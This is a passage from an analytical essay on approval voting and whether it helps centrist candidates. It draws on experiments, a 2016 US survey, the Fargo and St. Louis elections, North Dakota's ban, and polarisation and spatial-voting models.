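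The theory of strategic voting predicted individual ballots very well under plurality and approval voting. It did poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to calculate and voters used simple rules of thumb instead. Under the transferable vote, voters mostly ranked the candidates sincerely.

The approval result is encouraging for a centrist at the median, because strategic approval voters should elect that candidate when voters and candidates are spread along a line. The sincere rankings leave the same candidate vulnerable to the centre squeeze.

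A German Research Foundation summary of the project *Approval Voting: Economic Theory and Experimental Evidence* reports that approval voting also favoured compromise more than plurality voting did in a series of other experiments. The result barely changed when the researchers described the choice as "us vs. them" or put participants under psychological pressure. "Compromise" there means an option that is more equal or more efficient for the group, which is related to, but not the same as, a candidate between two camps.

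Baujard and Igersheim point out the usual objections to laboratory results. Most participants are students, and there are no real politicians. Paying participants less the further the winner is from their position also determines in advance how they feel about compromise, which is uncertain in a divided country.

### The 2016 survey in the United States

The Center for Election Science, Aaron Hamlin's nonprofit, commissioned a survey in the last days before the 2016 presidential election. Igersheim and colleagues, who include Hamlin, analysed the answers of 2,347 people from a panel meant to represent American adults, rather than relying on voters who chose to take part outside a polling station. Each person filled in four ballots in random order: plurality, approval, score (0 to 5 for each candidate) and a ranking of their top three. They also rated how much they wanted each candidate to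 win, regardless of the candidate's chances.

Half of the sample saw the four main nominees, and approval ballots changed little for them. Clinton led Trump by 50.1 to 42.0 percent, and 74 percent of people marked only one name. The other half saw nine names, including Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic primary to Clinton, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York who had left the Republican Party to become an independent. The table gives the results for five of the nine.

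| Candidate | Plurality | Approval | Average score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 |
| Donald Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 |
| Bernie Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 |
| Ted Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 |
| Michael Bloomberg | 4.4% | 11.7% | 1.67 |

Clinton and Sanders were effectively tied on approvals. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample at random, Clinton came first in only about 60 percent of the draws. By the honest ratings, Sanders was the Condorcet winner and would have beaten Clinton 54 to 46. Instant-runoff voting eliminated Sanders in third place, and Clinton then beat Trump.

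Igersheim and colleagues call Sanders an inclusive candidate, and Clinton and Trump exclusive ones, but Sanders was well to the left of Clinton. Bloomberg best fits the idea of a middle candidate among those on the list, and he came sixth under both plurality and approval voting. Of Clinton's approvers, 13 percent also approved of him, as did 7 percent of Trump's, whereas Bayrou had the approval of nearly half of each side in 2007. Bloomberg had decided not to run and might have done better with a campaign, but the comparison gives some idea of how far a centrist can fall short of the support that the models require.

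Even with nine names on the ballot, 49 percent of respondents approved only one. Counting blank ballots, respondents approved an average of 1.15 candidates with four names and 1.61 with nine. The nine-name average is lower than in any of the French experiments. Igersheim and colleagues think the difference may come from what people are used to, since French voters often see several serious candidates in a first round and Americans usually see two.

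Comparing the two halves of the sample also tests whether people have a fixed approval radius. If they did, adding five candidates would leave approval of the others unchanged. But Clinton's approval fell by ten points and Trump's by eight. Their average scores hardly moved, so people did not like them any less. Voters seem to have raised their standards when better options were available, much as they would under Weber's above-average rule.

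Most approval ballots in the survey were also consistent with strategic voting. When the ballot listed nine candidates, about 80 percent of people marked whichever of Clinton and Trump they preferred and not the other. Nearly all the rest marked neither. They may have been protesting, or thinking more about whom they liked than about who could win, which is easier in a poll than in an election.

The survey was also a weak forecast. Clinton led Trump by seven points on its four-candidate plurality ballot but won the actual popular vote by two points.

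In all of these studies except the laboratory ones, the candidates had chosen their positions and run their campaigns for a different voting rule, a problem that a better sample can't solve. Igersheim and colleagues acknowledge that another rule would have changed the parties' strategies and perhaps the list of candidates. Under approval voting, Sarkozy and Royal would have had good reason in 2007 to court each other's supporters, or at least Bayrou's, and either might have gained enough approvals to pass him. They would also have had more reason to attack him. Bayrou may have seemed harmless to many people who approved him because he was in third place, but he would not have if the polls had shown him winning.

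## What have public elections under approval voting shown?

Two American cities have used approval ballots in binding elections. Fargo, North Dakota, used them for city offices in 2020, 2022 and 2024, before the state banned the method. St. Louis, Missouri, has used them in its city primaries since 2021. Candidates in both cities knew when they decided to run that approval voting would be used, which was not possible in the French and German experiments. But there have been only a few races, and most of the evidence on the candidates' positions comes from local reporters' descriptions.

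### Fargo's three elections

Fargo changed its voting method because candidates kept winning with little support. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by Reform Fargo, the volunteer group that campaigned for the change, describes a 2015 race in which Tony Gehrig beat five rivals for a city commission seat with 21.8 percent of the vote. In 2016, when each voter could mark two names, eleven people ran for two seats, and the winners had the support of 30.4 and 28.1 percent of voters. A citizens' task force recommended approval voting, but the commission refused to put it on the ballot, so Reform Fargo collected signatures. The measure passed in November 2018 with 63.5 percent of the vote.

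| Race | Candidates | Winners and the share of ballots marking them | Marks per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, two commission seats | 7 | John Strand 44%, Arlette Preston 42% | 1.8 |
| 2022, mayor | 7 | Tim Mahoney 65% | 1.6 |
| 2022, two commission seats | 15 | Denise Kolpack 42%, Dave Piepkorn 38% | 3.1 |
| 2024, two commission seats | 7 | Michelle Turnberg 46%, John Strand 45% | 2.2 |

These percentages are less certain than they look. Fargo's law required officials to report the share of ballots marked for each candidate, but the state reported each candidate's share of all the marks. A supporter of the ban later told legislators that only 13.86 and 12.58 percent of voters had elected the two commissioners in 2022, but those figures were the commissioners' shares of the marks.

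Unofficial estimates, by contrast, overstated the winners' support. Supporters reported that both winners in 2020 had passed 50 percent, based on 18,805 ballots. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) traced that ballot total to a preliminary count and found that voters had cast 23,819 ballots, so neither winner had a majority. The institute is Czech and promotes a related voting method.

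The 2022 mayoral figures have a similar problem. *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022), a page on the results website approval.vote, uses an estimate of 15,090 ballots. The revised version of *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin, 2022) gives 1.37 marks per ballot. If the number of marks is unchanged, there were about 17,500 ballots, and about 56 percent of them approved Mahoney. The 2024 ballot count is also an estimate, so the 2024 shares may be too high as well.

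Mahoney, the incumbent, was a moderate in the sense that many voters found him acceptable, but the results don't show whether he stood near the median voter or between two camps. He would almost certainly have won under plurality voting too. Preston, who came second, received fewer than half as many approvals. To beat him in a plurality election, she would have needed the votes of nearly everyone who approved her, and more than half of the people who approved him would have had to vote for someone else.

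The commission races are harder to judge, partly because they fill two seats at once. In 2020 Preston finished about 700 marks ahead of Tony Grindberg, who came third. Raleigh (2020) points out in *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* that vote-splitting could easily have changed a result that close. Voters averaged 1.6 marks in 2018 under the old two-vote limit, and only about 0.2 more under the new rule. Without records of individual ballots, nobody can say whose extra marks those were, or whether they decided the second seat.

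The 2024 result does not fit the usual prediction that approval voting favours moderates. Turnberg, who finished first, calls herself a conservative. KVRR's *Turnberg, Strand Win Seats on Fargo City Commission* (2024) reports that Al Carlson, a former Republican leader of the state House, came third and Preston, by then an incumbent, came fourth. One opponent of the ban used Turnberg's victory to argue that approval voting did not favour the left. Her victory also suggests that a candidate with a clear ideological label could finish first under approval voting in Fargo, at least when there were two seats to fill and 46 percent was enough to lead.

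The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, polled 505 likely voters with the firm Change Research around the 2020 election. Raleigh reports that 71 percent found the method easy and 62 percent liked it. Among Democrats, 81 percent said they could vote for their favourite without worrying about electability, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The reported answers describe voters' experience and don't show whether the winners were nearer the middle.

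### Why North Dakota banned it

Ben Koppelman, a Republican state representative in North Dakota, sponsored a ban on approval voting in 2023. The legislature passed it, but Governor Doug Burgum, also a Republican, vetoed it as an infringement of local control, and the Senate failed to override the veto. In December 2024 the state's attorney general concluded that Fargo's ordinance took precedence over conflicting state ballot law. Koppelman and other legislators introduced a new bill in January 2025. The House passed it 75 to 16, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it that April. The law also bans ranked-choice voting, which no North Dakota city was using.

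Koppelman objects to approval voting's tendency to elect moderates, which its supporters advertise. In MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026), he said it elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. In written testimony in the North Dakota Legislature's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), he argued that candidates stop campaigning honestly because they fear losing second and third choices, so voters end up with someone "less principled or less candid". He also argued that extra marks dilute support for a voter's favourite, and that candidates respond by encouraging bullet voting.

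Two of these complaints conflict, because if most voters mark only one name, candidates gain little from being everyone's second choice and have less reason to blur their positions. Both could still happen in one race, with front-runners asking for single marks while weaker candidates court everyone. Kolpack testified that approval voting had been part of her campaign strategy in 2022, and a Reform Fargo organiser quoted by Hamlin noticed door-knockers handing out information on more than one candidate. That is some evidence of cooperation, but we cannot tell from vote totals whether anyone became less candid. Turnberg's win does show that an openly conservative candidate could finish first.

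Other supporters of the ban had different reasons. Michael Howe, the Secretary of State, wanted one system across the state, and most of his specific criticisms concerned the complicated counting of ranked ballots. Those criticisms do not apply to approval ballots, because officials just add up the marks. A citizen who had canvassed in 2022 reported confusion over which races allowed several marks and said that many voters had spoiled their votes in other races by marking too many names. Opponents of the ban, including Mahoney, mostly defended the city's right to choose its own method.

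### Fargo's first mayoral race after the ban

Mahoney did not run again, and Fargo chose his successor by plurality voting in June 2026. The table compares the official 2026 result, from *North Dakota Election Results*, with the 2022 approval result, based on 15,090 ballots.

| Place | 2022, approval voting | Share of ballots | 2026, plurality voting | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tim Mahoney | 64.6% | Josh Boschee | 46.7% |
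| 2 | Arlette Preston | 32.1% | Michelle Turnberg | 27.7% |
| 3 | Shannon Roers Jones | 24.6% | Denise Kolpack | 15.2% |
| 4 | Hukun Dabar | 18.1% | Dave Piepkorn | 8.2% |
| 5 | Michael Borgie | 9.0% | Sekou Sirleaf | 2.2% |
| 6 | Sheri Fercho | 6.1% | | |
| 7 | Dustin Elliott | 3.8% | | |

Boschee was a Democratic state senator, although the race was officially nonpartisan. MPR News described the field as two conservatives, two liberals and one moderate, without naming them. Turnberg was one of the conservatives, so unless Boschee was the moderate, the moderate got 15 percent or less. On the podcast Plain Talk, Boschee said that voters wanted people who would get to work rather than people "hung up on ideology". Winners often explain their victories this way, but if he is right, plurality voters rejected Turnberg for mayor as too ideological, two years after approval voters had put the same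 candidate first for the commission.

Approval voting would probably have elected Boschee as well. To catch Boschee, Turnberg would have needed approval from about three-quarters of the people who voted for the other three candidates, even if none of them approved Boschee. Kolpack could have caught him more easily because Boschee's and Turnberg's supporters could also have approved her. She would have needed approval from about 37 percent of everyone else's voters if Boschee gained no approvals, and about half if a fifth of his rivals' voters approved him. In the 2012 French experiment, a third of other candidates' voters approved Bayrou, so Kolpack could have won but probably would not have.

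It is also unclear whether Boschee was the Condorcet winner. To beat Turnberg head-to-head, he needed only about one in eight of the voters who chose neither of them. The result against Kolpack would have depended on whether conservatives united behind her, which plurality ballots do not record.

The drop from 65 percent to 47 isn't a reliable estimate of the ban's effect, because the two percentages measure different things. In 2022 voters could choose several candidates, and in 2026 only one. The elections also differed in other ways. Mahoney was the sitting mayor in 2022, whereas the 2026 race had no incumbent. About 21,600 people voted for mayor in 2026, at least 4,000 more than cast ballots in 2022. The voting rule may also have affected who ran and how they campaigned. Andrew Eggers, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told MPR News that a plurality race with five candidates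 had "already failed", because the parties should have narrowed the field first.

To separate the effect of approval voting from other influences, researchers would need either to have the same voters fill in both kinds of ballot for the same candidates, as in France, or to compare many similar cities that changed their rules at different times. Fargo has held only one mayoral race with approval ballots.

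### St. Louis in 2021

A moderate's victory under plurality voting pushed St. Louis towards approval voting. Lyda Krewson won the 2017 Democratic mayoral primary, which in practice decided who became mayor, with 32 percent of the vote to Tishaura Jones's 30 percent and Lewis Reed's 18 percent. MCI Maps' *"Approval Voting" in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* (2021) describes Krewson as a white moderate who beat three prominent African American candidates.

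In November 2020, St. Louis voters passed Proposition D with 68 percent of the vote. It made city elections nonpartisan and introduced an approval voting primary that sends the top two candidates to a runoff. The African American Aldermanic Caucus opposed it, arguing that it would produce false consensus candidates who tried to alienate as few people as possible. Many heavily Black wards narrowly voted against it.

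| Candidate | Approval, March 2021 | Approval, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tishaura Jones | 57.0% | 33.2% |
| Cara Spencer | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| Lewis Reed | 38.6% | did not run |
| Michael Butler | did not run | 24.9% |
| Andrew Jones | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Marks per ballot | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Runoff in April | Tishaura Jones 52%, Spencer 48% | Spencer 64%, Tishaura Jones 36% |

The first approval primary did not produce the consensus candidate that the caucus feared, and both moderates lost. MCI Maps classifies Tishaura Jones and Spencer as the most progressive of the four candidates, and Reed and Andrew Jones as more moderate.

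Whether Reed was a middle candidate depends on whether the middle is geographic or ideological. Geographically, he stood between the two finalists. Tishaura Jones dominated the mostly Black north of the city, and Spencer, the only white candidate, was strongest in the whiter south. Reed had support across the city but, according to KBIA's *6 takeaways from a landmark St. Louis election* (2021), did not come first in any ward. On a left-right line, he was to the right of both finalists. His 39 percent approval fell short of the half or so that a middle candidate needs, despite endorsements from most of the aldermen and more money than in his earlier campaigns.

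The KBIA reporters think Jones and Spencer would have reached the runoff even if each voter had been limited to one vote, because Jones did so well in Black wards. That is a reasonable guess about Jones but a less secure one about Spencer. She led Reed by about 3,500 votes, and ward totals don't show how many of her votes came from people who preferred another candidate.

Ward totals show that voters in whiter wards marked more names, and suggest that many in Black wards marked only one, often Jones. MCI Maps offers two explanations, that these voters rejected the new system or that they did not like the other candidates. If they rejected the system, approval voting gives less influence to the voters who distrust it most, because it rewards extra marks. Ward totals cannot settle which explanation is right, because they do not show which names each voter marked.

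Jones was a moderate only in the sense of being widely acceptable. She beat Spencer in the runoff, though the vote split heavily along racial lines, with much higher turnout in many white areas. Nobody tested her one on one against Reed.

### St. Louis in 2025

Records of every ballot exist for the 2025 primary. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) finds that 67.2 percent of the 34,945 voters marked only one name. Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election* lists how many voters chose each combination of candidates.

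Spencer would have finished first under plurality voting too, assuming that everyone who marked only her would still have voted for her. Those 14,588 voters outnumber the 11,612 who marked Tishaura Jones, alone or with others, so Spencer would have led no matter how the people who marked several names had used a single vote.

Jones would very probably have finished second. She had 6,730 voters who marked only her. To pass that total, Butler would have needed nearly three-quarters of the voters who marked him alongside someone else, and Jones would have had to gain nothing from those who marked her with another candidate.

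Spencer was also the Condorcet winner among primary voters, as far as approval ballots can show. About 59 percent marked her but not Tishaura Jones, 53 percent her but not Butler, and 59 percent her but not Andrew Jones. Each of these is a majority of all ballots, so the voters who marked both or neither could not have reversed any of these results.

Judging by the ballots, Butler looks most like a candidate between the two camps. Among voters who approved Spencer, 22 percent also approved Butler, as did 20 percent of those who approved Jones. These shares are similar, but both are far below half. Butler's own approvers favored Spencer, with 61 percent also approving Spencer and 27 percent also approving Jones. We can't tell from the ballots whether he was politically in the middle or simply acceptable to about a fifth of each side.

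Spencer's two campaigns are a reason for caution in attributing these results to the voting method or to moderation. In 2021, when reporters counted her among the progressives, she had 46 percent approval. Four years later, against the same main rival and under the same rule, she had 68 percent. St. Louis Magazine's *Spencer topples Jones in St. Louis mayor's race rematch* attributes the change to discontent with Jones's administration, which had left many streets impassable for a week after a January snowstorm and had several scandals. A model that places candidates on a line could explain the 22-point rise only by a change in Spencer's position or the voters' positions, but the most likely cause was that voters thought the mayor was doing a bad job.

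### California's proposed approval primary

Supporters now want to use approval ballots on a much larger scale. In September 2026 the campaign group California Approves filed the Approval Voting for Primary Elections Act, which covers primaries for state and congressional offices. Voters could mark every candidate they approve of, and the top two would still advance to the November general election. The group filed after the June 2026 primary for governor, in which 61 candidates ran and the two who advanced received 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote.

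Winger (2026), in *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, reported on November 19 that the measure's backers had permission to start collecting signatures. They need 546,651, and the measure would be an ordinary law, not a constitutional amendment. According to California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), they have 180 days from the official summary to collect them and are aiming for the November 2028 election.

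Backers of approval voting argue that candidates should "win broadly, not just intensely". Under plurality voting, a candidate with a small, committed base can advance while most voters split their votes among others. They also say that under approval voting, a candidate with 51 percent support and 49 percent opposition could lose to a rival with 55 or 60 percent approval. They cite St. Louis, where the leading candidate's share rose from 32 percent in 2017 to 57 percent and then 68 percent under approval voting. Much of that rise came from the rule change itself, because voters could mark only one name in 2017 and any number afterwards.

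The first part of the argument fits the proposal well, since 61 candidates can split the vote in almost any way. Approval voting could also put two candidates from one side on the November ballot. If 55 percent of voters mark the same two Democrats and 45 percent mark one Republican, both finalists are Democrats, and Republican voters can then help elect the one they dislike less.

The claim about 51 percent fits a single-round election better than this one. Suppose 51 percent of voters mark Ann and 60 percent mark Bob, including 11 percent who mark both but prefer Ann. If no third candidate does as well, both advance. In November each voter has one vote again, and if everyone votes for the finalist they prefer, Ann wins 51 to 49.

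## Do real electorates have one peak or two?

Every model so far assumed a known arrangement of voters. In a real country, researchers have to measure that arrangement, and the number of peaks they find depends heavily on what they ask. The United States is the best country to study because researchers have asked very large samples of Americans about their party, their ideology and dozens of policies.

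Many Americans place themselves in the middle when surveyed. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in which 22.9 percent called themselves moderate or middle of the road and another 17.1 percent said they hadn't thought much about ideology. When asked about party, 34 percent first said they were independent or supported some other party. Many independents name a party they lean towards if pressed, so the count of independents depends on whether interviewers ask a follow-up question.

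Supporters of the two parties have meanwhile moved apart. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, cite Pew Research figures based on ten questions about political values. In 1994, 64 percent of Republicans were more conservative than the median Democrat, and 70 percent of Democrats were more liberal than the median Republican. By 2017 the figures were 95 and 97 percent.

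Those percentages are weaker evidence of two peaks than they look. If Democrats and Republicans were equal in number and each formed a bell curve of the same width, the centres of the curves would have to be more than two standard deviations apart for the combined electorate to have two peaks. The 95 percent figure implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, and 97 percent about 1.9, so that electorate would have one broad, flat peak. Independents would probably fill in the middle further. Atkinson and Ganz also cite estimates of individual voters' positions that have two clear peaks, which is more direct evidence.

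District averages have split too. In *Robust Electoral Competition*, Atkinson and Ganz plot the average policy views of each congressional district. In the Congress that began in 2009, the distribution had one peak, slightly right of centre. By the 118th Congress, which began in 2023, it had two, at −0.13 and 0.12. But districts can separate without any voter changing their mind. If two districts are each half left-wing and half right-wing, both have an average in the middle. Redrawing the boundary to give each side its own district moves one average left and the other right.

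### Electorates built from party loyalty

The most detailed attempt to connect the shape of American opinion to voting rules began with Alaska, which first used instant-runoff voting in 2022. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *'Spoiler' Alert* (2024), Nathan Atkinson and his co-authors examined the ballots and found that the method eliminated candidates in the middle, and that in one race out of three the winner was not the most representative candidate.

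In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) then asked what would happen if every state adopted the method. They built an electorate for each state from the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of more than 50,000 people. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure and re-examine the result in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*.

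The construction divides a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal sections. Strong Democrats go in the leftmost section. Democrats who report a weaker attachment, and people who only lean Democratic, go in the next one. People who lean to neither party go in the middle, and Republicans mirror the Democrats on the right. Each simulated voter gets a random position within their section. In most states this gives two peaks, with much of the electorate in the two outermost sections. On the Election Law Blog, Foley noted that some states have a single peak. McCune and colleagues say these tend to be firmly Democratic or Republican states, such as Massachusetts and North Dakota.

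The simulation picks four voters at random as candidates, and everyone ranks the four by distance. Atkinson and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times per state and compared the instant-runoff winner with the Condorcet winner, who on a line is the candidate nearest the median voter. The instant-runoff winner was further from the median on average, and the gap was largest in the most polarised states.

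When a simulation draws its candidates from the voters, the assumed shape of the electorate affects the result twice, through the votes and through the choice of candidates. If only a tenth of voters are in the middle section, about two-thirds of the simulated elections have no candidate from it. In real elections, centrists decide whether to run, and parties and donors influence who can.

The effect on a centrist also depends on which voters move outwards. In a simpler model, Atkinson and Ganz put one candidate, M, at the median and draw one rival at random from each half of the electorate. With voters spread evenly from −1 to 1, M is on average the first choice of a quarter of the voters on each side. If half of the right-wing voters between 0 and 0.5 move beyond 0.5, M's average share of that side falls to 16 percent. If instead half of the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 move beyond 0.75,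 M's share rises to 27 percent, because nobody beyond 0.5 would ever have put M first and the rival from that side is now likely to be more extreme. So a centrist loses support when the middle empties out, but can gain when people who were already far away move further. With a fixed approval radius, a centrist loses nothing when voters who were already out of reach move away.

### The same survey with a different question

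McCune and colleagues doubt that strong attachment to a party means an extreme position. A far-left voter may think the Democrats are much too cautious and decline to call themselves a strong Democrat, and a right-wing libertarian may lean to neither party. The opposite error seems just as likely, since a loyal Democrat with mild opinions is placed in the outermost fifth of the line.

They used another question from the same survey, in which people place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The answers formed three peaks in most states, at "liberal", "middle of the road" and "conservative". People seem reluctant to call themselves "somewhat" liberal or conservative, so the dips between the peaks may reflect the wording more than people's opinions.

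McCune and colleagues then made a two-peaked version by moving some of the people who had chosen "middle of the road". They moved strong Democrats and people who leaned Democratic to "liberal", and "not so strong" Democrats to "somewhat liberal". They moved Republicans in the same way on the conservative side. Oddly, this puts people who only lean towards a party further from the middle than its "not so strong" members. McCune and colleagues don't claim that either version shows what the electorate really looks like.

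The two versions use the same respondents from the same survey, but the median voter falls in a different place in each. California's median voter is at −0.13 ("somewhat liberal") in the two-peaked version and at −0.04 ("middle of the road") in the three-peaked version.

The table shows the average distance between the winner and the median voter in simulated four-candidate elections, averaged across the states and the District of Columbia. One step on the seven-point scale is a distance of about 0.14. Bucklin voting counts first-choice votes, then adds second-choice votes, and so on until a candidate has a majority.

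| Rule | Two peaks, full rankings | Three peaks, full rankings | Two peaks, "most realistic" | Three peaks, "most realistic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing the Condorcet winner | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.173 | 0.133 |
| Bucklin voting | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.163 | 0.134 |
| Borda's points | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.166 | 0.130 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.183 | 0.144 |
| Plurality voting | 0.197 | 0.156 | 0.203 | 0.175 |

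When voters rank every candidate and the electorate has two peaks, the instant-runoff winner is 41 percent further from the median than the Condorcet winner, close to what Atkinson and colleagues found. With three peaks, the difference is 30 percent. The 41 percent gap is small in absolute terms, at less than a third of a step on the seven-point scale.

Results for individual states change much more than the average. In Alaska the difference falls from 36 percent with two peaks to 12 percent with three, and in Michigan it falls from 41 percent to 22. In Vermont it rises from 14 percent to 21. A claim about how badly a particular state would fare under instant-runoff voting therefore depends a good deal on which survey question the researcher picked.

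How people fill in their ballots makes a bigger difference. In the "most realistic" simulations, some voters stay home, everyone is slightly unsure where the candidates stand, and voters do not rank candidates more than 0.26 away from them. The gap between the two rules then shrinks to 6 percent with two peaks and 8 percent with three. Incomplete rankings cause most of the narrowing. Adding them alone to the two-peaked electorate raises the Condorcet figure from 0.101 to 0.144 but barely changes the instant-runoff figure. Condorcet methods use every ranking on the ballot, whereas instant-runoff voting never uses many of the lower ones.

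A cut-off of 0.26 works like an approval radius. A candidate at the exact centre is within reach of everyone who is "somewhat" liberal or conservative. The same candidate reaches only about a third of the "liberals" and "conservatives", where the outer peaks are, and nobody beyond them. McCune and colleagues did not simulate approval voting, but a centrist who needed approvals from these more distant voters would face the same shortage.

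They chose the cut-off so that about a third of voters would rank only one candidate, as happens in real American ranked elections. It is less clear that people stop ranking because of distance. They point out that a voter at −0.5 with candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 might rank all three to keep the candidate at 0.4 from winning. When they made voters stop ranking at random, the gap with two peaks was 18 percent, roughly halfway between the other results. Other simulations contradict these results. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, published by the research firm Mathematica, also includes incomplete ballots and polarisation, and still finds a large and consistent advantage for Condorcet methods.

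Two voting rules can also have similar average distances but often elect different people. In Michigan, with three peaks and the "most realistic" voters, the instant-runoff winner is on average 0.116 from the median and the Condorcet winner 0.122, but the two rules elect different candidates in about 35 percent of elections. Instant-runoff voting elects more candidates who are somewhat liberal or in the middle, and the Condorcet method elects more who are somewhat conservative.

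### Who scores as a moderate?

Averages are more misleading when researchers use them to describe a single voter. Suppose a survey covers ten issues, each scored from −1 for the most left-wing position to 1 for the most right-wing. One person takes the middle position on every issue and averages 0. Another takes the most left-wing position on five issues and the most right-wing on the other five, and also averages 0. Both look like moderates on a plot of these averages, and a large group of people like the second would appear as a peak in the centre.

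A candidate who takes the middle position on every issue agrees completely with the first voter. The second voter is a full point away from that candidate on every issue, as far as a voter at the extreme left on all ten. If the approval radius is too small for the consistent extremist to approve the candidate, this "moderate" won't approve either.

Fowler and colleagues tried to tell these people apart by the pattern of their answers. If the conservative answer is unpopular on the first of three proposals, more popular on the second and most popular on the third, a person slightly left of centre would answer liberal, liberal, conservative. Someone who answers conservative, liberal, liberal has given the same number of conservative answers, but no position on a left–right line explains why they gave the conservative answer only on the proposal where it is least popular.

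They applied this idea to more than 280,000 people surveyed between 2012 and 2018. Their statistical model sorts respondents into three types. The first type give answers that fit a position on the left–right line, the second have real opinions that don't fit one, and the third answer as if at random. Fowler (2022), summarising the work in a London School of Economics blog, reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans are of the first type and that most of those are moderate. However, the number of moderates depends on where the boundary is drawn. When Fowler and colleagues compare groups, they count the middle third of the first type as moderates, which makes moderates about a quarter of the public whatever their opinions are.

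They checked the sorting against two questions about the minimum wage, one on abolishing it and one on raising it to 15 dollars an hour. The people the model put in the middle of the line were the most likely to oppose both. On a separate set of questions that the model had not used, these people also took unpopular positions (those held by under 35 percent of respondents) less often than liberals or conservatives did.

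Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the sorting is biased towards classifying people as fitting the line. The first type covers many patterns of answers, because its members can be anywhere from far left to far right, while the second type has a single typical pattern for all its members. If some people are economically left-wing and socially conservative, and others are the reverse, the model can assign only one of these groups to the second type. The other group usually ends up on the line, near the middle.

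To test this, they invented 15,000 respondents who answered 75 questions on 15 issues. For a third of them, views on each issue were unrelated to views on the others. The model classified three-quarters of this group as fitting the left–right line, and it labeled them moderates about twice as often as it did the people who really fitted the line. In another test, they generated data with the same correlations between answers as the real surveys, but with only one type of respondent. The model still classified about the same share of people as fitting the line.

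This shows that the figure of three-quarters is unreliable, but not that centrists are rare. The check on unpopular positions is some evidence that centrists exist, because people with strong but mixed views would be expected to take unpopular positions on both sides. The minimum wage questions are weaker evidence, because people who oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and setting it at 15 dollars could hold a wide range of opinions, and a yes-or-no question can't identify a middle position by itself.

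More detailed questions suggest that only a minority of voters hold moderate views. Broockman and Lauderdale cite Broockman's 2016 study, in which only 18 percent of voters wanted a policy more moderate than both parties' on the typical issue. People with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to want such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives. They also cite a 2018 study by Ahler and Broockman, in which only 30 percent of voters preferred a candidate who shared their general ideology to one who matched their particular mix of positions. Centrists are probably common enough to matter in a close election, but many people whose average scores fall near the centre are not centrists.

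The two sides agree that these voters are unusually willing to switch. Fowler and colleagues estimate that in elections to the House of Representatives, moderates' votes are four to five times as responsive to the candidates' ideologies as those of liberals and conservatives. But if Broockman and Lauderdale are right, the voters in the middle want different things, and a candidate cannot win them all over by being moderate on every issue.

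Opinions also shift, so any chart of them describes one moment. An essay in the Boston Review criticises campaign strategists for treating voters' preferences as more stable and coherent than they are.

### The missing median

If voters' views on one issue don't predict their views on another, a single left–right line omits information that affects who wins. Alós-Ferrer and Granic encountered this problem with German parties. With two or more issues, usually no candidate can beat every possible rival one on one.

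In this example, three equal camps of voters differ on two issues, such as taxes and immigration, each measured from 0 to 8. One camp is at 0 on both issues, another is at 8 on taxes and 0 on immigration, and the third is at 0 on taxes and 8 on immigration. Among the candidates, Ann is at 0 on both issues, Bob is at 4 on both, and Cat is at 3 on taxes and 0 on immigration. The table gives the distance from each camp to each candidate.

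| Camp's position (taxes, immigration) | Ann (0, 0) | Bob (4, 4) | Cat (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5.7 | 3 |
| (8, 0) | 8 | 5.7 | 5 |
| (0, 8) | 8 | 5.7 | 8.5 |

Ann is at the median on both taxes and immigration, because two of the three camps are at 0 on each issue. She still loses to Bob, who is nearer to two of the camps. Cat beats Bob and Ann beats Cat, each by two camps to one. This happens even though every voter prefers closer candidates.

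To be unbeatable, a candidate has to be at the median in every direction. If more than half of the voters are strictly on one side of any straight line through the candidate's position, a rival who stands slightly over on that side is closer to all of them and wins. With one issue there are only two directions to check, so the median voter's position always meets this condition. With two issues there are infinitely many, and a position is at the median in all of them only if the voters balance around it almost perfectly. Ann is not at the median along the diagonal, because both of the other camps are on the same side of her.

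Calling someone "the median candidate" is therefore a claim about one particular scale. Scoring Californians by self-description puts the median in a different place than adjusting those scores for party, and neither score necessarily predicts who would win a two-way contest. Ranked ballots are better evidence because they record those contests directly, without a left–right scale. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the House of Representatives, the ballots showed that the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten both the Democrat Mary Peltola and his fellow Republican Sarah Palin one on one, although he had the fewest first choices.

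Approval ballots don't record two-way contests in this way, and in the three-camp example they can elect a candidate who isn't at the median on either issue. If every voter approves anyone within 6 of their own position, one camp approves Ann, two approve Cat and all three approve Bob. Bob wins with 100 percent approval, although two-thirds of the voters prefer Cat to him.

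## When is the middle candidate best for the voters?

Bob's win looks bad if the test is who would beat whom one on one. Another test is the total utility of all voters. If utility falls in proportion to distance, Ann is best because she has the smallest total distance to the three camps, 16 against 16.5 for Cat and 17 for Bob. If utility falls with the square of distance, Bob is best, with a total squared distance of 96 against 107 for Cat and 128 for Ann. The two calculations use the same voter positions and rankings, and differ only in how much each further step away hurts a voter.

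### Median, mean or peak

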